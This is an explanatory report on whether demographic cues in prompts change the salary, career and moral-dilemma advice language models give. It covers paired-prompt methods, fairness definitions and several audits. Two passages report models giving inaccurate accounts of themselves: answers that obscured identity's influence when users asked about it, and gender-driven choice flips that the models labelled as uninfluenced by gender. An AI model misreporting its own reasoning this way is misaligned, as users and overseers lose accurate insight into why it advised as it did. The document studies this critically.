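# Does demographic framing change the advice language models give? Telling training-data bias from prompt effects

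## What demographic framing is and how its effect is measured

A request to a language model has demographic framing when it includes information about the gender, race, age or class of the person it concerns. Many people now ask language models for advice about jobs, pay, health and relationships. To test whether demographic framing changes that advice, researchers usually send a model two versions of the same request that differ only in the part signalling the demographic attribute.

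The following two prompts adapt one that Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave to three models in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. In both, a user with a bachelor's degree in computer science and three years of freelance experience as a developer has an offer to work as a software engineer at a large tech company in Seattle, and asks what starting salary to request. A line above the request reads "User is a man" in one version and "User is a woman" in the other. The prompts are otherwise identical.

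Suppose the man gets the answer $140,000 and the woman $132,000. One run of each version is weak evidence, because the man might get $132,000 on the next try. A gap that remains over many runs and many job offers is much better evidence. If the user asked whether to take the job at all, the difference would be a yes to one and a no to the other. In a page of advice, it might be a more cautious tone or a negotiating tip that only one of them received.

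The line that signals the attribute is called the cue, and the two versions are called paired prompts. A cue can be a label like this one, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation, and Tonneau and colleagues found that the choice of cue can reverse the direction of a result. Paired designs are older than language models. In a 2004 field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites this experiment as a forerunner of its own work.

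### Who carries the attribute

A prompt can attach the same attribute to three different parties.

| Carrier | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The user | "I am a woman. What salary should I request?" |
| A person in the story | "The applicant is a 30-year-old woman. Should our firm make her an offer?" |
| A role for the model | "You are a woman. Answer the following question." |

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied framing of the user by sending ChatGPT models real requests and changing only the first name that the system had on file. They call their subject first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person in the chat rather than towards people whom a system ranks or screens. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions about a third person, such as whether to hire an accountant or approve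 a loan, and varied that person's age, race and gender. The practice of assigning the model a role comes mostly from research that uses models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared several ways of assigning a role ("You are a…", "Think of a…", or a short mock interview) and found that the format changed how stereotyped the resulting portraits were.

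A result for one carrier is weak evidence about another. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, point out that a model could pass every third-person test, never recommending against a Black applicant, and still give vaguer career guidance to users whose names suggest low status. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found a similar contrast. When they gave models a role and a multiple-choice knowledge test, scores differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons between roles, and in only 2 after correction for the number of tests. When they attached the attribute to the user and asked for salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons differed significantly. The contrast is only suggestive, because the task changed along with the carrier.

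Studies of moral judgment isolate the change of perspective better, although they do not vary demographics. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models decided who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Retelling a conflict from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits such as a different time of day. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o gave the narrators of moral dilemmas an average score of 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. *ABHBench* (2026), which casts the model as an android that must act, reports that third-person results cannot replace first-person ones.

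However, when Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their scenarios in the first person, the direction of the demographic differences stayed the same. This shows that a pattern can persist when the perspective changes, but the result comes from one model, Claude 2.0, giving yes-or-no answers. A study of advice to users still has to check whether the same holds there.

A prompt can also give demographic information about both the model and the user. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, instructed models to "adopt the identity of my husband" and in some versions added that the user was the wife. Anyone who attributes a gap in such an experiment to gender has to specify whether they mean the model's assigned gender or the user's.

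### The cue effect

The basic quantity is an average difference. Let $Y(A,s)$ be the model's answer to scenario $s$ with cue $A$, and $Y(B,s)$ its answer to the same scenario with cue $B$. Over $N$ scenarios,

$$\text{cue effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\bigl[Y(A,s)-Y(B,s)\bigr].$$

Because answers vary from run to run, each $Y$ should be an average over several runs. If the man's figure is $8,000 higher than the woman's for one job offer, the same for another and $2,000 lower for a third, the cue effect is the average of these differences, $2,000.

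The average gap can be zero even when every user got advice that depended on gender, because gaps of plus and minus $8,000 cancel out. When the advice is a choice, researchers therefore often also report the flip rate, the share of scenarios in which the choice changes when only the cue changes. A high flip rate with a cue effect near zero means that the cue changes many choices, but not consistently in one direction.

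What $Y$ stands for depends on the question:

- For a choice, it is the probability of a yes. Tamkin and colleagues converted that probability $p$ to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, because a scenario in which the model already answers yes 95% of the time leaves almost no room to see favourable treatment. On their scale a score of +1.0 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 73%.
- For a number, such as a salary, the difference is in dollars and needs no conversion.
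- For a ranking, it is the position of an option, for example where management stands in a list of suggested careers.
- For free text, someone has to turn the text into a measurement first.

Free text is the hardest output to measure and the closest to ordinary use. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest measuring the richness of the language, the stance (how often the text hedges, how warm it is), which points the advice covers, and whether the stated facts stay the same. They tried part of this on requests in Spanish from users with Chilean names. Differences were small overall but more noticeable in employment advice. GPT-4o mini's tone was 0.48 standard deviations more positive for users whose names suggested high status. With Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model, the tone for those users was 0.37 standard deviations less positive. A study that measures ten features has ten chances of finding a difference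 by luck, so Abeliuk and colleagues ask researchers to fix their measures in advance.

### Training, the prompt, and four sources of difference

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. It has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and absorbs the associations in that writing, including those between gender and occupation. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of well-handled requests, then use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answer they prefer.

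Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini "What is 44:4" on behalf of two users, Melissa and Anthony, before and after reinforcement learning, the last step of training. Before it, the response to Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, and the response to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterward, both users got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This is only one example, but across four models and a set of tasks chosen because they showed bias, ratings of harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning.

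Post-training can probably add tendencies too. Claude 2.0 answered yes more often for women and for non-white people than for white men in otherwise identical cases. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the cause was either the preferences of the people who rated its answers or an overreaction to training examples meant to counter racism and sexism. They could not test either explanation because retraining a large model to separate such causes is expensive.

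A gap in advice can't be attributed to the training data or the prompt alone, because every reply depends on both the model's weights and the prompt. Another request from Eloundou and colleagues, "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", shows this. The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. With the names Ashley and Anthony on file, the mix of the two readings was close to even for one name and 95 to 5 for the other. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", both names drew the same 95-to-5 mix. The model had learned something that tied the name to the field, but with the same weights, a word unrelated to gender determined whether that link affected the replies. Different training might also have removed the gap.

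A difference in the advice two people receive has four possible sources, and experiments can at least partly distinguish them.

A model may have learned to respond to the attribute itself, for example by suggesting a lower salary when it takes the user for a woman. Tonneau and colleagues looked for this effect with race by having each model guess the user's race from the same prompts and comparing the guesses with the advice. The guesses predicted the advice in 7 of 9 combinations of model and task. However, a guess made on request is only indirect evidence of what happens inside the model when it isn't asked to guess.

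The cue may also bring other features with it. A name suggests class and age as well as gender, and a dialect changes grammar and formality. Researchers call such a feature a confound if it could explain the difference by itself. In the same analysis, the reading difficulty of the prompt predicted the advice in all 9 combinations. The clearest case is the model OLMo-2, which never identified a writer of African American English as Black but whose answers shifted more with that dialect than those of the other two models. Something in the wording must have changed its answers without any measurable inference about race. This sensitivity to wording also comes partly from training, since a model has to learn its response to informal grammar somewhere, but it differs from a response to race and would need a different remedy.

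Some answers will match a stereotype by chance. Suppose a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the name. A quarter of random pairs will then match the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reversed cases from the stereotyped ones, which leaves zero in this example. Flip rates need a similar correction because they count changes in both directions. They can be compared with the noise floor, which is how often an answer changes when the prompt stays the same. The noise floor was between 4% and 13% for the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, so most of the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after trivial edits may have been noise.

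Finally, different groups may ask different questions. If women mentioned part-time work more often when asking about a job offer, they would on average receive different advice even from a model that answered identical requests identically. Paired prompts cannot detect this difference because they keep the request the same and change only the demographic cue. Eloundou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since people in different groups write differently and about different topics, and swapping a name changes neither. Men and women could therefore receive quite different advice even if the cue effect is zero.

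### When a difference counts as bias

A cue effect is a measurement. To call it bias, one has to add that the attribute should not have mattered. The standard way of making this precise is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined for systems that make predictions about people. A decision about someone is fair in this sense if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, take a person who belongs to group $g$ and about whom the system knows the facts $x$. Let $D_g$ be the decision the system reaches, and $D_h$ the decision it would have reached had the person belonged to group $h$. Fairness then requires

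$$\Pr(D_g=d\mid x,g)=\Pr(D_h=d\mid x,g)$$

for every possible decision $d$ and every other group $h$. Moving the person to group $h$ also changes whatever group membership causes, such as some of the facts in $x$, but leaves all other background factors as they were.

Their example is an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also buy red cars more often but have no more accidents than other drivers. The insurer therefore overcharges them, even though it never looks at race. For the same reason, deleting "woman" from a prompt does not guarantee equal treatment if a name or turn of phrase still suggests gender.

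Paired prompts only approximate this definition. If the software engineer in Seattle had been born a man, his degree and work history might have been different too, but the paired prompt changes only one word. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises this problem for counterfactual fairness in general, since someone must first choose which alternative world to compare with and how close it should be to the real one. For advice, the comparison that keeps the user's history the same is usually more relevant, because users want to know what to do given the history they have.

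Kusner and colleagues also take as given which attributes deserve protection. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object to treating every difference as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model would ignore group membership, although a correct answer about the American military draft has to distinguish men from women. They separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, where the researcher must state the values behind the test. Whether a difference is unfair also depends on the carrier. Lutz and colleagues note that a model playing survey respondents should give different answers for different groups if the groups hold different opinions.

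Tonneau and colleagues meet the objection by restricting their questions. Their salary prompts include everything that may legitimately affect pay, so any remaining gap between groups counts as bias. This method assumes only that the right figure, whatever it is, should be the same for both users. It doesn't require knowing that figure, which matters because negotiation advice has no objectively right answer, as Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*.

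Even that can be disputed. An adviser who believed that employers punish women for bold opening offers might deliberately suggest a lower one as more realistic. Whether that is good advice or passes the employers' prejudice on to the applicant is a normative question in Wang and colleagues' sense, and measuring the size of the cue effect does not settle it.

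## Audits of career, salary and negotiation advice

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested whether language models give equally qualified men and women different negotiation advice, using 86,000 queries in two experiments. The models set higher salary targets for men. They also gave more priority to flexibility and family leave when advising women, and to company shares and relocation when advising men.

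### Two experiments on job negotiation

In the first, exploratory experiment, Born and colleagues based their open-ended prompts on how mid-level and senior professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two American universities. In each of 6,000 queries, the user stated a gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The prompts deliberately gave little other information, leaving the model to fill in what such a person might want. The researchers then sorted the 139,151 employment terms in the answers, about 23 per answer, into categories.

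Men's salary targets were $2,408 higher than women's on average, and higher in all six combinations of age and occupation. Standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both, but less standard items differed by gender. Advice to women accounted for 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave, while advice to men accounted for 61% of the mentions of equity (shares or options in the company) and 89% of the mentions of client engagement.

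For a stricter second experiment, Born and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The only cue was a first name with matching pronouns. The researchers used several stereotypically white names for each gender to limit the influence of any one name. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, and ranked 25 employment terms drawn from the first experiment.

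All four models set higher salary targets for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. In standard deviations, the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time at the low end of that range and 65% at the high end. The models also recommended wider salary ranges for men, by $919 to $6,892. This may partly result from the higher targets, since a range set as a percentage of the target widens as the target rises.

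In the ranking task, 10 of the 25 terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Born and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means a term tended to rank higher for women. The last column below gives a rough estimate of each term's chance of a high rank in advice to a woman if its chance in advice to a man is 50%.

| Term | Odds ratio | Chance for a woman if a man's is 50% |
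| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Wellness programmes was the only term without a significant difference, although a similar category had leaned 68% towards women in the first experiment. Because the terms are ranked against each other, some must move down when remote work and parental leave move up, so the 14 terms that favoured men are not independent findings.

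To see whether the pattern followed traditional gender roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the lower the models ranked it for men relative to women (correlation −0.71, 95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45). The relationship held in each of the four models.

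### Reading the shares and the pooled gap

The 80% figure for childcare support is the share of its mentions that were in advice to women, not the share of women who got the recommendation. The split would be 80 to 20 if childcare support appeared in 8% of the answers to women and 2% of the answers to men, but also if it appeared in 80% and 20%. The difference between women and men would be 6 answers in 100 in the first case and 60 in 100 in the second, so the figure alone doesn't show how often a real user would notice.

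Born and colleagues write "80% recommended for women vs. 20% for men" in their text, which is easy to misread, but their chart caption defines the figure correctly. In *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits*, a report for human resources managers, Wilson (2026) also correctly describes it as a share of mentions. Wilson adds that the first experiment used a GPT model, so the 80% comes from one model family.

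The pooled salary gap across the four models was $5,820, but it depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the pooled figure should be close to a simple average of the four gaps, which implies that the other three models average about $2,500. Real users do not divide evenly among these models. If a tenth of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rest split evenly among the others, the average gap would be about $3,800. If nine tenths used it, the gap would be about $14,600. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled estimate is sensitive to weighting, and they put more emphasis on the direction of the gap, which was the same in every model.

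### Salary advice by persona

In the 2025 salary test by Sorokovikova and colleagues, the user names one attribute, says they are applying for a job such as senior specialist in medicine in Denver, and asks what base salary to request as an opening offer. The model may answer only with a number. The researchers chose Denver because Geiger and colleagues had set an earlier test in the San Francisco Bay Area, where technology salaries are unusually high. They covered five fields at junior and senior level and ran every version 30 times on each of four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus.

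Their total of 111 significant differences in 400 comparisons covers ethnicity and migrant type as well as gender. For each model, field and level, they compared one pair of sexes, six pairs of ethnic groups and three pairs of migrant types (expatriate, migrant and refugee), so only 40 of the 400 comparisons set a man against a woman. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the usual 5% threshold, so it cannot explain the total, but the total doesn't show how many of the differences were between men and women. The researchers do report cases in which women got substantially lower figures than men, as well as lower figures for people of colour and for refugees.

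The migrant labels are also hard to interpret. The prompt gives no education or work history, so "refugee" may suggest a recent arrival with foreign qualifications. Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the labels with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly more than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because they deliberately chose the extremes, this result shows how far the effects of labels can add up but is weak evidence about a typical user. They concede that few people would mention all three attributes in one question, but point out that an assistant with a memory could collect them over many conversations.

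A model that suggests lower salaries for women may still favour them in other tasks. In another experiment from the same study, users asked whether their answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. Wherever the result differed significantly by sex, the models accepted women's answers more often, even when the answers were wrong. The direction of the salary gap can also depend on how the prompt signals identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), which signalled identity through writing style, found higher salary recommendations for women than for men.

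Press coverage of the salary test was more dramatic than the paper. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) featured two answers in which ChatGPT's o3 model told a woman to request $280,000 and a man to request $400,000. Each figure came from a single reply, shown in screenshots credited to Ivan Yamshchikov, who co-wrote the paper. The paper did not include o3. The Next Web also wrote that the prompts gave both users the same education and experience, but the paper's prompt states only the field and level of the job.

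Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* objected that the article had shown extreme values instead of typical ones. The blogger sent the same prompt to o3 once for each sex, and the woman got the higher figure. As the blogger acknowledged, this is no better as evidence than the original pair.

### Tone and hedging

Two users can also get the same recommendations in different tones. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in career advice from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote 30 requests and put a description of the user before each one: younger or older, male or female, and born in the United States or an immigrant. The eight combinations produced 240 answers per model, which a fixed format kept to about 150 words each. They then used automatic tools to score how positive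 the answers were and to count polite phrases, discouraging words and hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps".

Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 hedged most for younger men, averaging 0.73 for those born in the United States and 0.77 for immigrants, compared with 0.40 for older women born in the United States. Llama hedged less, with no clear pattern by age. Its answers differed most in positive tone, which was lowest for older immigrant women.

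The hedging gap is small in practice. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define their measure as hedging words per 100 words, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.73 is about half a word per answer. All the averages they report are multiples of one thirtieth, which is what plain counts averaged over 30 answers would give. If they are plain counts, the younger men got one more hedging word in every three answers.

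The statistical evidence is weak too. Eight identities make 28 pairs, and the researchers compared every pair on four measures in both models, making 224 comparisons. About 11 of these would pass the 5% threshold by chance. The paper presents the largest differences in tone and hedging, and only three of those pass, without any correction for the number of tests. The strongest has a p-value of 0.012, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time, whereas a standard correction for 28 pairs would require less than 0.2%. With only one answer per prompt, the study also can't measure how much answers to the same prompt vary. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues fairly describe their results as hypothesis-generating.

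Larger studies may yet confirm the idea. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how five models justify decisions in four domains and found medium-to-large differences between demographic groups in the length, sentiment and hedging of the justifications. However, justifying a decision is a different task from advising a user.

### Are the models predicting real preferences?

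The main objection to calling these differences bias is that they may reflect real differences in average preferences. If women on average care more about flexible hours and men more about pay, an adviser who knows only a user's gender might do best to start from those averages. Born and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

Born and colleagues first reply that the practice would be unfair and discriminatory even if the group averages were correct. They argue that the models engage in what economists call statistical discrimination, which is treating individuals according to their group's average when information about the individuals is missing.

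Suppose that 60% of women and 45% of men would rather have flexible hours than equity. A model that recommends flexibility to women and equity to men is right for 60% of women and 55% of men. A model that recommends flexibility to everyone is right for 60% of women and 45% of men. If men and women ask equally often, using gender raises overall accuracy from 52.5% to 57.5%, but 40% of women still get the wrong recommendation.

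The objection has some merit here, because a common list for everyone also relies on an average and fits some people badly. But a chatbot can ask users what they want, which would help far more than guessing based on gender.

The second reply is that circumstances shape preferences. Born and colleagues cite Jalal's *Screening Women Out?*, an experiment with 20,088 job advertisements on Pakistan's largest online job platform. Jalal required employers to state the pay in a random selection of the advertisements and left this optional in the rest. The requirement raised women's applications to large firms by 95% and men's by 59%. Jalal concludes that women turn to flexibility when they cannot find out the pay.

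*The Price of Flexibility* (2026), G²LM|LIC's summary of the experiment for policymakers, reports that large firms paid more but were less likely to state salaries or offer remote work. Among advertisements without stated pay, remote jobs drew 169% more applications from women and 71% more from men. When employers had to state the pay, women's applications to remote jobs fell by 79 percentage points, while men's behaviour remained stable.

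This evidence only partly supports the reply. Women in the experiment still valued flexibility moderately more than men did, and applicants on one Pakistani platform may differ a lot from American managers. But the experiment does show that people's past choices can be a poor guide to their preferences when they chose without knowing the pay. If a model learned from such choices that women want flexibility, its advice would treat a lack of information as a preference.

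The objection is much weaker for salary targets, because few people of either sex want less pay for the same job. Its defenders could argue instead that employers offer women less and that the models predict the market. In *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, Tadjfar and Wang (2025) examine job offers to graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Women received lower initial offers than men in the same occupation at the same employer, but the entire gap was in signing bonuses and equity, not base salary. The findings also held in a national sample of highly skilled workers.

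For candidates like these, a lower salary target for women would not match the market. Advice that gives equity a lower priority for women would also steer them away from the part of the offer where the gap is. Tadjfar and Wang found that women negotiated as often and as successfully as men, which weakens the argument that women should ask for less because employers punish them for asking. But their main data come from people at the start of their careers, while the users in the first experiment by Born and colleagues were 35 or 45.

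A model that accurately believes women are paid less could advise a woman to ask for a higher salary, to offset the gap, or a lower one, because it predicts she will be offered less. When asked to explain its salary figure in a test published on the blog Birchtree, o3 cited the lower pay of female physicians as a reason for a woman to open 5 to 10% above the 75th percentile of local salaries. An explanation written on request may not show how the model arrived at its number.

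The objection also assumes that models give information about groups roughly the weight it deserves. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this with simulated patients in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. Four language models had to choose which of two patients to treat first. Some fields in each description varied with a hidden group label, and the researchers controlled how well those fields predicted the patient's risk.

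In one version, the models saw 80 examples in which the group-linked fields predicted nothing. Changing a patient's fields to those typical of the other group still changed the models' probability of choosing that patient by 21 to 29 percentage points. A simple statistical model fitted to the same examples showed an average change of zero. As Wu and Xiao made the fields more informative, the statistical model's reliance on them rose to 23 points, while the language models' reliance barely changed. Career advice may work differently, but this result means that the existence of a real average difference between groups is not enough to show that a model is tracking it.

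Distinguishing stereotyping from a fairly accurate forecast of preferences would require comparing the models' rankings, term by term, with what women and men actually want. The ratings that Born and colleagues collected don't allow this comparison, because they measured which terms people associate with breadwinners and caregivers. Those associations probably overlap with average preferences, so a correlation of −0.71 is compatible with either explanation.

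### When users want tailored advice

Users often want advice that takes their personal circumstances into account. A woman who writes that she is expecting a child, or a man who writes that his wife is, probably wants to hear about parental leave. The prompts in Born and colleagues' experiments mentioned no children, family plans or preferences, so the models had only gender to base such advice on.

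Results are harder to interpret when users state their gender than when they give a name. Someone who asks how to negotiate "as a woman in finance" may well want advice specific to women, so the first experiment could be criticized for inviting tailored advice. The second experiment largely addresses this criticism because it found the same pattern with first names, which don't request tailoring.

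In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that models made racially stereotypical recommendations both when users revealed their identity on purpose and when only indirect cues suggested it. When users asked about the influence of identity, the models' answers obscured it. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose this influence.

Disclosure would help with negotiation advice too. If an answer explained that parental leave came first because the user seemed to be a woman, she could correct the assumption. Without the explanation, she sees only a sensible list. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare the terms it offers men and women, while a candidate never sees the advice an otherwise identical user received.

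The same assumptions can also hurt men. Wilson cites Forbes contributor Kim Elsesser's point that the advice steers men away from caregiving. A father who would have liked parental leave may never think to negotiate for it. Born and colleagues did not test whether users follow the advice, so how much either sex loses in practice is unknown.

### Where the difference comes from

Born and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether the differences come from the pretraining data, the later training on human feedback, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) or the sampling procedure that picks each next word. They suggest that the models may favour answers that a user of a given gender would be expected to approve of, but say that their design cannot establish this.

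The tenfold difference between the salary gaps of Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not identify the source either, because the models come from different companies and differ in both data and training methods. Born and colleagues write that finding the responsible stage would require controlled changes to the training data, comparisons between versions of a model saved at different points in training, or analysis of the model's internal workings.

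## Value dilemmas in which only the gender of the people changes

The negotiation prompts left the models to guess what a user wanted, so a gap between men and women could reflect a guess about average preferences. In a dilemma between two people, the model has less to guess because the prompt includes what each person proposes, and the model only has to choose between the proposals. If its choice changes when the two people swap genders, average preferences are a poor explanation, because the proposals stay the same.

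Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, using 13 models that newer ones have since replaced. They wrote 29 disagreements between married couples, such as whether one partner should stay at home with the children, and asked each model who was right. Only the first names indicated gender. Every model sided most often with women, less often with people who had gender-neutral names, and least often with men. Their bias scores, converted to percentages, show that GPT-4o sided with the woman in about 60% of disputes between a man and a woman, and the older text-davinci-002 in about 82%.

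Levy and colleagues suspected that models associate household matters with women. They acknowledged that names are only a proxy for gender, that they had not tested other wordings of their scenarios, and that all their topics were domestic.

### A benchmark built on ten values

*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) addressed two of these weaknesses with the Realistic Value Decision Benchmark, which uses explicit gender labels instead of names and covers citizenship, the workplace and education as well as the family.

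Each dilemma sets two values against each other, drawn from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten values that are likely to be universal: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz (2022) arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, serve similar goals, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. One axis runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). People can pursue opposing values such as achievement and benevolence through different acts, but not in a single act.

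*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) uses a later version of the theory with nineteen values and groups them by whether they concern oneself or one's relations with others. Someone choosing between a promotion and a partner's needs is usually weighing a value from each group.

Ten values make 90 ordered pairs, because achievement against benevolence counts separately from benevolence against achievement. For each pair, the benchmark has five scenarios in each of the four domains. Every scenario has a normal version, with manageable or reversible consequences, and an extreme version, with consequences such as permanent harm, which makes 3,600 dilemmas in total. A DeepSeek model drafted candidates in Chinese, three graduate annotators screened them for plausibility, and the researchers drew the final set at random from those that passed.

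### One dilemma in five versions

In an invented dilemma with the same structure as those in the benchmark, two siblings who own a restaurant are deciding how to use their savings. One proposes opening a second branch, which puts achievement first. The other proposes paying the rent of an aunt who has lost her job, which puts benevolence first. The versions of the dilemma differ only in the gendered words used for the siblings.

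| Version | Proposes the branch | Proposes helping the aunt | A model's possible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gender | Older sibling | Younger sibling | Help the aunt |
| Two men | Older brother | Younger brother | Help the aunt |
| Two women | Older sister | Younger sister | Help the aunt |
| Man, then woman | Older brother | Younger sister | Help the aunt |
| Woman, then man | Older sister | Younger brother | Open the branch |

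Five versions form ten pairs. Here the last version gets a different choice from the other four, which all agree, so the choice flips in 4 of the 10 pairs. In the last two rows, where the siblings swap genders, the choice matches what the sister wants both times.

Some models favour an option because it is listed first or second. Liu and colleagues therefore sent every version twice, once with the options in each order, which makes 36,000 prompts per model. Unlike most real users' prompts, each one also named the two values, the severity and the gender of the roles, and asked the model to report whether gender had influenced its choice.

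The seven models were GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Max and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. None of them is close to today's strongest models.

### How often choices flip, and in whose favour

Changing only the gender cues changed 6.37% of choices on average across all ten comparisons and all seven models. Qwen3-Max had the lowest average (3.37%) and Llama 3 8B the highest (9.61%). The rate was lowest for comparisons between two men and two women (5.01%) and highest when a man and a woman swapped roles (8.12%), although a plain average of the seven models' published rates for that swap is 7.96%.

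Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' answers depend more on which gender proposes what than on whether the prompt mentions gender. If mentioning gender were the main cause, they argue, the largest differences would be between the version without gender and the others. Their conclusion holds for four of the models, but the two Llama models and GLM-4 9B flipped more often in at least one comparison with the version without gender than in the role swap.

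On their own, these flip rates are weak evidence that gender matters. Trivial edits flipped a similar share of verdicts in the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. Liu and colleagues measured how much answers vary between repeated runs only for Qwen2.5-7B, which gave almost identical answers in three runs. They set every model to temperature 0, so that it always picks the most probable next word, but this does not guarantee identical answers from a commercial service. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may change its answer after any small edit.

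The direction of the flips is much better evidence. If the choice flips when the roles swap gender, the model chose either the woman's proposal both times or the man's both times. Random variation, or a general sensitivity to wording, should produce about equal numbers of each. But 69% to 99% of the flips favoured the woman's proposal, depending on the model.

The published percentages for GPT-4o mini correspond to 530 flips in 7,200 comparisons (3,600 dilemmas in two orders), with 450 favouring the woman's proposal and 80 the man's. If each flip were a coin toss, about 265 would favour the woman, with a standard deviation of about 12. This understates the uncertainty because the two orders of the same dilemma are not independent, but the tilt was also significant in all seven models under a permutation test that treats each dilemma as one unit.

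| Model | Flips when the roles swap gender | Share of flips favouring the woman's proposal | Woman's proposal chosen minus man's | Flips with a "No Influence" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 84.9% | 5.1 points | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 96.5% | 5.2 points | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 98.5% | 9.1 points | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 97.8% | 7.7 points | 96.6% |
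| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 68.8% | 3.7 points | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9% | 77.6% | 5.4 points | 4.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.7% | 85.9% | 4.1 points | 76.9% |

The direction of the flips also limits how many could be noise. If causes unrelated to gender produce equal numbers of flips each way, they can account for at most 160 of GPT-4o mini's 530 flips. These would be the 80 that favoured the man and 80 of those that favoured the woman. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 436 of 699. Those 436 could be noise, or the model could side with women in some scenarios and with men in others. Repeated runs would help to distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues repeated only Qwen2.5-7B, where almost all flips went one way.

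The ranking of the models depends on the measure. Llama 3 8B has the most flips, but Qwen3-14B has the largest tilt towards women's proposals.

### Two measures that are really one

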